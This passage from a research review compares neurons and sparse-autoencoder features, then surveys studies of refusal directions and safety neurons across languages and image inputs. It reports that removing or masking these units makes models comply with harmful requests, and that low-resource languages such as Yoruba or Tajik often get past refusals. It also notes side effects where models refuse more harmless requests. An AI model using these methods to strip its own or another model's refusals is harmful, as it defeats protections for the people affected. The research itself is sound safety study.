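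The evidence on causal effects is mixed. Features approximated image-steering vectors better than neurons did, but neither unit was clearly better at explaining verb agreement, and features could not reproduce the English signal. Comparisons also often vary the type of unit and its location at the same time. Deng and colleagues' features act on the whole residual stream, while a neuron's activation affects only what one feed-forward block adds to it. A fair test would compare neurons with features of the same block's output, and change that output by the same total amount in both cases.

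Neuron activations and output weights reproduce the feed-forward block's output exactly, but an SAE only approximates the vectors it reconstructs, and small errors can have large effects. When Rajaram and colleagues replaced the vectors of LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's accuracy on questions about images fell slightly. When they replaced the vectors of all tokens, accuracy fell to near chance and the model stopped giving coherent answers. They attribute this to training the SAE mainly on captions and testing it on multiple-choice questions. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a model's vectors well on one kind of text and badly on another.

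SAEs also take a lot of computation and memory. An SAE with 131,072 features for vectors of 2,048 entries needs about 537 million weights, half to compute the features' strengths and half for their directions. Covering all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B takes about 8.6 billion weights, roughly seven times as many as the model has. Researchers must also train new SAEs for each model, and often for new kinds of input. Neurons are already part of the model, so researchers can follow the same ones throughout its training, as Riemenschneider and Frank did with BLOOM.

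## Safety and refusal units across languages and modalities

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with fraud. Most of this training uses English, and models refuse less reliably in languages with little training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful prompts into 13 languages and used a classifier to judge whether each answer was a refusal. The table shows the percentage of prompts that three instruction-tuned models did not refuse:

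| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

The amount of training data is only part of the explanation, since Korean text is not scarce. The measure also overstates the danger, because any answer that isn't a refusal counts as compliance, even a confused or useless one. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B failed to refuse 24% of harmful prompts in Belarusian, while a separate measure of successful attacks gave 16%.

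A model could fail to refuse harmful prompts in Yoruba because it has no mechanism for refusing in that language, or because Yoruba prompts don't activate the mechanism it uses in English.

### One refusal direction, many languages

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that refusals in English depend largely on a single direction in the residual stream. The direction is the difference between two averages:

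$$r = \bar v_{\text{harmful}} - \bar v_{\text{harmless}}$$

Here $\bar v_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\bar v_{\text{harmless}}$ are the model's average vectors on harmful and harmless prompts, both taken at the same layer and token position. If refusals in Thai depend on the English direction, removing that direction should make the model refuse less in Thai.

Wang and colleagues ran this test on models from four families. Refusals largely disappeared in every language that the models had originally handled safely, regardless of script. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had the same effect. Adding a direction instead strengthened refusals. With the English direction added, Gemma 2 9B did not comply with any harmful prompts in most languages, and its compliance rate in Yoruba fell from 58% to 28%.

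The directions from different languages were also nearly parallel. Wang and colleagues argue that models still fail outside English because they separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly in other languages. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups of points lie far apart and near 0 when they overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese. But it was 0.32 for Yoruba, even though the model refused far less often in Yoruba than in German.

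*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) proposes a different explanation. A classifier could still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in all 23 languages tested, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of them (0.5 is chance). Some languages had a high AUROC but few refusals. Prompts in less-resourced languages also had smaller values along the harmfulness direction.

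The smaller values could explain the failures even if the model loses no information about which prompts are harmful. Suppose a model refuses when a prompt's value along the direction exceeds 5. In English, harmful prompts have values near 8 and harmless ones near 1, so the model refuses correctly. In Thai, harmful prompts have values near 4 and harmless ones near 2. A classifier could separate the harmful Thai prompts from the harmless ones perfectly, but the model would refuse none of them.

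### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only language with very little training data in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, in which Qwen2.5-14B complied with 25%, 88% and 92% of harmful prompts. When a rate starts at 92%, it has little room to rise, so Ivanova measured the share of that room that an intervention used up:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

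A rise from 92% to 96% gives a $\Delta$ of 0.5, as does a rise from 20% to 60%.

Removing the English direction raised compliance to nearly 100% in all four languages, so the few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik did depend on it. Removing the Belarusian direction had a similar effect, except on Bashkir ($\Delta$ = 0.13). Removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction either did not change compliance in those two languages or lowered it. When a model rarely refuses in a language, there are few refusals from which to compute a direction, so the direction may be mostly noise.

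Ivanova concludes that directions from such languages don't reliably affect refusals in any language. However, removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian, a $\Delta$ of about 0.63, and from 5% to 33% in English. The Tajik direction therefore seems to contain part of the shared signal.

Adding the English direction cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in these languages when given this direction, though far from reliably. Only the Belarusian direction was close to parallel with the English one, so the English direction can affect a language whose own direction is not close to parallel with it.

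### Safety neurons shared with English

The direction shows that languages share a signal, but not which units produce it. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2026) looks for those units in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its "neurons" are rows or columns of the attention matrices, not feed-forward neurons. For each language, the paper keeps the units that strongly influence the model's output on harmful requests but not on ordinary ones. It calls a unit shared if it is on both that language's list and the English list. Shared units make up less than 0.3% of the total.

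To test whether refusals depend on these units, the researchers masked the units by setting them to zero and measured the percentage of harmful requests that the models fulfilled, as judged by GPT-4o. The six less-resourced languages in the table are Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali, although that label hardly fits Chinese.

| Model | Units masked | Languages averaged | No masking | Random units | Selected units |
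|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | shared with English | six less-resourced | 18.1 | 18.4 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | each language's full set | the six and English | 15.6 | 15.4 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | shared with English | six less-resourced | 34.3 | 34.4 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | each language's full set | the six and English | 30.2 | 31.5 | 67.0 |

Masking random units changed little, so refusals depend on the selected ones. Masking the shared units had a much smaller effect than masking the full sets, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable. In Qwen3-8B, masking the shared units raised the rate by 9.5 points, and masking the full sets raised it by 25.9.

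The two averages cover different languages, but English can't explain the whole gap. Judging from the averages without masking, Qwen3-8B fulfilled only about 0.4% of the harmful requests in English. Even if masking the full sets had raised that to 100%, the average rate in the other six languages would still have risen by about 13.6 points. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B gives at least 27 points, against 6.3 for the shared units. Shared units therefore account for at most 70% of the full effect in Qwen3-8B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B.

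Zhang and colleagues also argue that languages with fewer safety units are less safe, but one of their tables suggests the reverse. They compared the 3% of units most influential on harmful requests with the 3% most influential on ordinary ones. In Qwen3-8B, the two lists overlapped by 94.2% for English and 90.8% for Bengali. If the lists are equally long, this leaves about 0.17% of all units as safety units for English and 0.28% for Bengali, the less safe language.

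Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, found much more sharing in feed-forward blocks. They selected 5,000 units for each of six languages and called the units on all six lists the safety kernel. Their totals are consistent with counting each neuron twice, once for its gate input and once for its second value. The kernel contains 0.12% of these units in Qwen3-8B and 0.15% in Llama-3.1-8B. Six random lists of 5,000 units would have practically none in common.

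In Qwen3-8B, masking the kernel raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 16.4% to 69.1%. Masking each language's full list raised it to 76.8%, and masking random units raised it to 17.6%. The kernel thus had nearly 90% of the full lists' effect with about a fifth as many units. The result for Llama-3.1-8B was similar.

The contrast with the attention study may mean that languages share more of their safety processing in feed-forward blocks, but the two studies also used different selection rules and languages. Neither result shows that the unshared units are unimportant, because if several groups of units can each support refusals, masking any one group may cause most of the loss of refusals. Masking only the units outside the kernel would test whether the unshared units matter.

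In a separate test, Xie and colleagues averaged the kernel's activations during refusals in English and Chinese, then added those averages while the models read harmful prompts in other languages. The models gave fewer unsafe answers, so the signal in these activations also works in other languages.

### Training only the English safety units

Zhang and colleagues used their findings to improve refusals. They trained the models on harmful requests paired with refusals, in English and in translation, and updated only the English safety units. This changed between 0.51% and 0.57% of the models' parameters. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on MultiJail, a multilingual set of such requests, averaged over seven languages:

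| Training | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 19.9 | 31.5 |
| All parameters | 8.8 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| Random units | 5.1 | 19.5 | 13.1 |
| English safety units, English data only | 23.5 | 21.7 | 11.0 |
| English safety units, all languages | 1.6 | 8.8 | 2.2 |

The method gave the lowest rate in every model. It also preserved general ability better than training all the parameters, which cut Gemma's score on a general knowledge test from 79.0 to 12.9. The choice of units mattered more in some models than in others. Training random units did nothing for Qwen3-8B on this test, but in Llama-3.1-8B it achieved 63% of the improvement.

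The translated data also mattered, since English data alone made Gemma and Qwen3-8B less safe. But the model didn't need examples in every language. Without Bengali in the training data, Llama-3.1-8B's rate for Bengali still fell from 66–73% to 13–15% on two test sets.

Zhang and colleagues don't measure how often the trained models refuse harmless requests and give only a few example answers as evidence. They also warn that using English as the reference could impose English-speaking norms on other cultures. Because they translated all the requests from English, the tests would miss harms that people describe differently in Bengali or Nepali.

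### Safety features tied to a language

Safety features found with sparse autoencoders are less universal across languages. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B in eight languages. For each layer and language, they selected the top five features of each of three kinds: "harm" features, whose activity at the end of a prompt predicts a harmful answer; "harmless" features, which predict a safe answer; and features that identify the language.

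Besides Jaccard overlap, they used a measure called decoder cosine, which compares the directions that the features add to the residual stream. For each feature in set $A$, it finds the most similar direction in set $B$, then averages the similarities:

$$\text{DecCos}(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\max_{j\in B}\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Suppose the safety features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the language features have (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). The sets share no feature, so their Jaccard overlap is 0. But the language features closest to each safety feature have cosines of 0.6 and 0.8 with it, so the decoder cosine, which is their mean, is 0.7. Changing the safety features would also change much of what marks the language.

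In the last third of the layers, the average decoder cosine between harm and language features was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen. In Gemma it ranged from 0.08 to 0.13, and for six of the eight languages the two sets had no feature in common. Upadhyaya and Sikdar attribute the difference to the models, but they also used different autoencoders. They trained their own for Llama and Qwen, partly on chat conversations, and used existing ones trained on the base model for Gemma. Testing both kinds on one model would show how much the choice of autoencoder matters.

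To find out whether the similarity has consequences, they set the top five Hindi harm features to zero at one layer while each model answered harmful questions in Hindi:

| Model | Decoder cosine, harm and language features | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Answers rated fully fluent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 27.2% | 8.2% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 50.9% | 19.6% | 79.3% |
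| Gemma 2 9B | 0.04 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 95.4% |

Llama's and Qwen's answers contained much less Hindi, while Gemma's stayed in Hindi. This fits the idea that the harm features in Llama and Qwen also help set the language of the answer. The judge's instructions counted incoherent answers as safe, so some of the apparent fall in harmful answers from Llama and Qwen may come from answers that became incoherent.

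The same experiment in Llama on MultiJail prompts gave a similar pattern. Zeroing the harm features cut the share of text in the prompt's language by 4 points in English, where the decoder cosine was 0.18, and by 20 points in Vietnamese, where it was 0.47. The cosine predicts the drop only roughly, since Chinese had the largest drop, 23 points, with a cosine of 0.41.

The largest shift came when Upadhyaya and Sikdar not only removed the Vietnamese harmless features but also replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. In Qwen, where the two languages' safety features were very similar (0.81), the share of Vietnamese text fell by 61 points. In Llama, where the similarity was 0.03, it hardly changed. When they repeated the Qwen experiment with safety features nearly perpendicular to the language features, the answers stayed in Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell by 2.4 points instead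 of 4.0.

English safety features overlapped least with those of other languages. In the late layers, the Jaccard overlap between English and any other language was at most 0.03 in Llama, while Arabic and Russian harm features in Qwen reached 0.52. The low overlap is compatible with the finding that an English refusal direction works in many languages, because that direction averages everything that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, whereas the overlap depends on only five features per language. Sparse autoencoders may also split a shared concept by language, as they do with pictures and captions.

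Even if every language shares a refusal signal, changing safety features can also change the output language, and the size of this side effect differs between models.

### Harmful requests with images

Two studies extend the search to vision-language models. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, April 2026) uses requests in ten languages, with the harm mainly in the picture or mainly in the text. It scores feed-forward neurons by average activation times the length of the output weights, then excludes those that also score highly on harmless requests. Because it averages activations before taking the absolute value, a neuron with large positive activations on some prompts and large negative ones on others could score near zero. *One Anchor for All* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, July 2026) avoids this problem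 by averaging absolute values.

The July study looks for neurons that both modalities and languages share. It first keeps neurons linked to both image and text risks in one language, and then those that also pass this test in English. The final set pools the results from five other languages, so a neuron can qualify by matching English and just one of them. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded in Qwen3-VL-8B after the researchers masked different sets:

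| Neurons masked | Harm mainly in the image | Harm mainly in the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 19.6 |
| Random (July) | 28.3 | 20.3 |
| Shared by modality but not by language (July) | 34.8 | 26.4 |
| Shared by modality and language (July) | 50.4 | 51.0 |
| All safety neurons (April) | 51.2 | 58.4 |

Masking the neurons shared by both had nearly the same effect as masking all the safety neurons had in the April study, although the two studies selected neurons with different settings. Scores on mathematics and on questions about images changed little, so the masked model had not simply broken down.

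In the April study, the neurons for image risks and text risks overlapped by about 70% to 80% within a language. Overlap between languages was lower, about 55% to 60% among French, Spanish and German and 30% to 40% between Chinese and European languages. The overlap between modalities may be inflated because every request contained both a picture and a question. To find the neurons, the researchers also added an instruction that called the input harmful and required a refusal, and a neuron that responds to this instruction would be counted for both image and text risks. Requests with only text or only a picture, without the instruction, would be a better test.

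Training the selected neurons helped, but in the April study, which trained on all ten languages, the choice of neurons made little difference. Harmful requests succeeded 6.2% of the time for image risks and 5.5% for text risks, compared with 7.7% and 7.3% when the researchers trained random neurons instead. The choice mattered more in the July study, which used only English data. The rates there were 10.0% and 6.9% for the shared neurons and 19.3% and 12.4% for random ones. The gains extended to Arabic, Finnish, Norwegian and Russian, which the researchers had not used to find or train the neurons. Across these four languages, the average rate for image risks fell from 35.2% to 13.0%.

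Fei Shen co-authored all four neuron studies in this section, so they are not independent of one another. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) also supports sharing across modalities. It found that refusal directions computed from text alone made Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 refuse more harmful requests with images, but also more harmless ones. The July training method had a similar side effect in Gemma 3 4B, which refused 4 of 218 harmless requests before training and 20 after, while refusals in Qwen3-VL barely changed.
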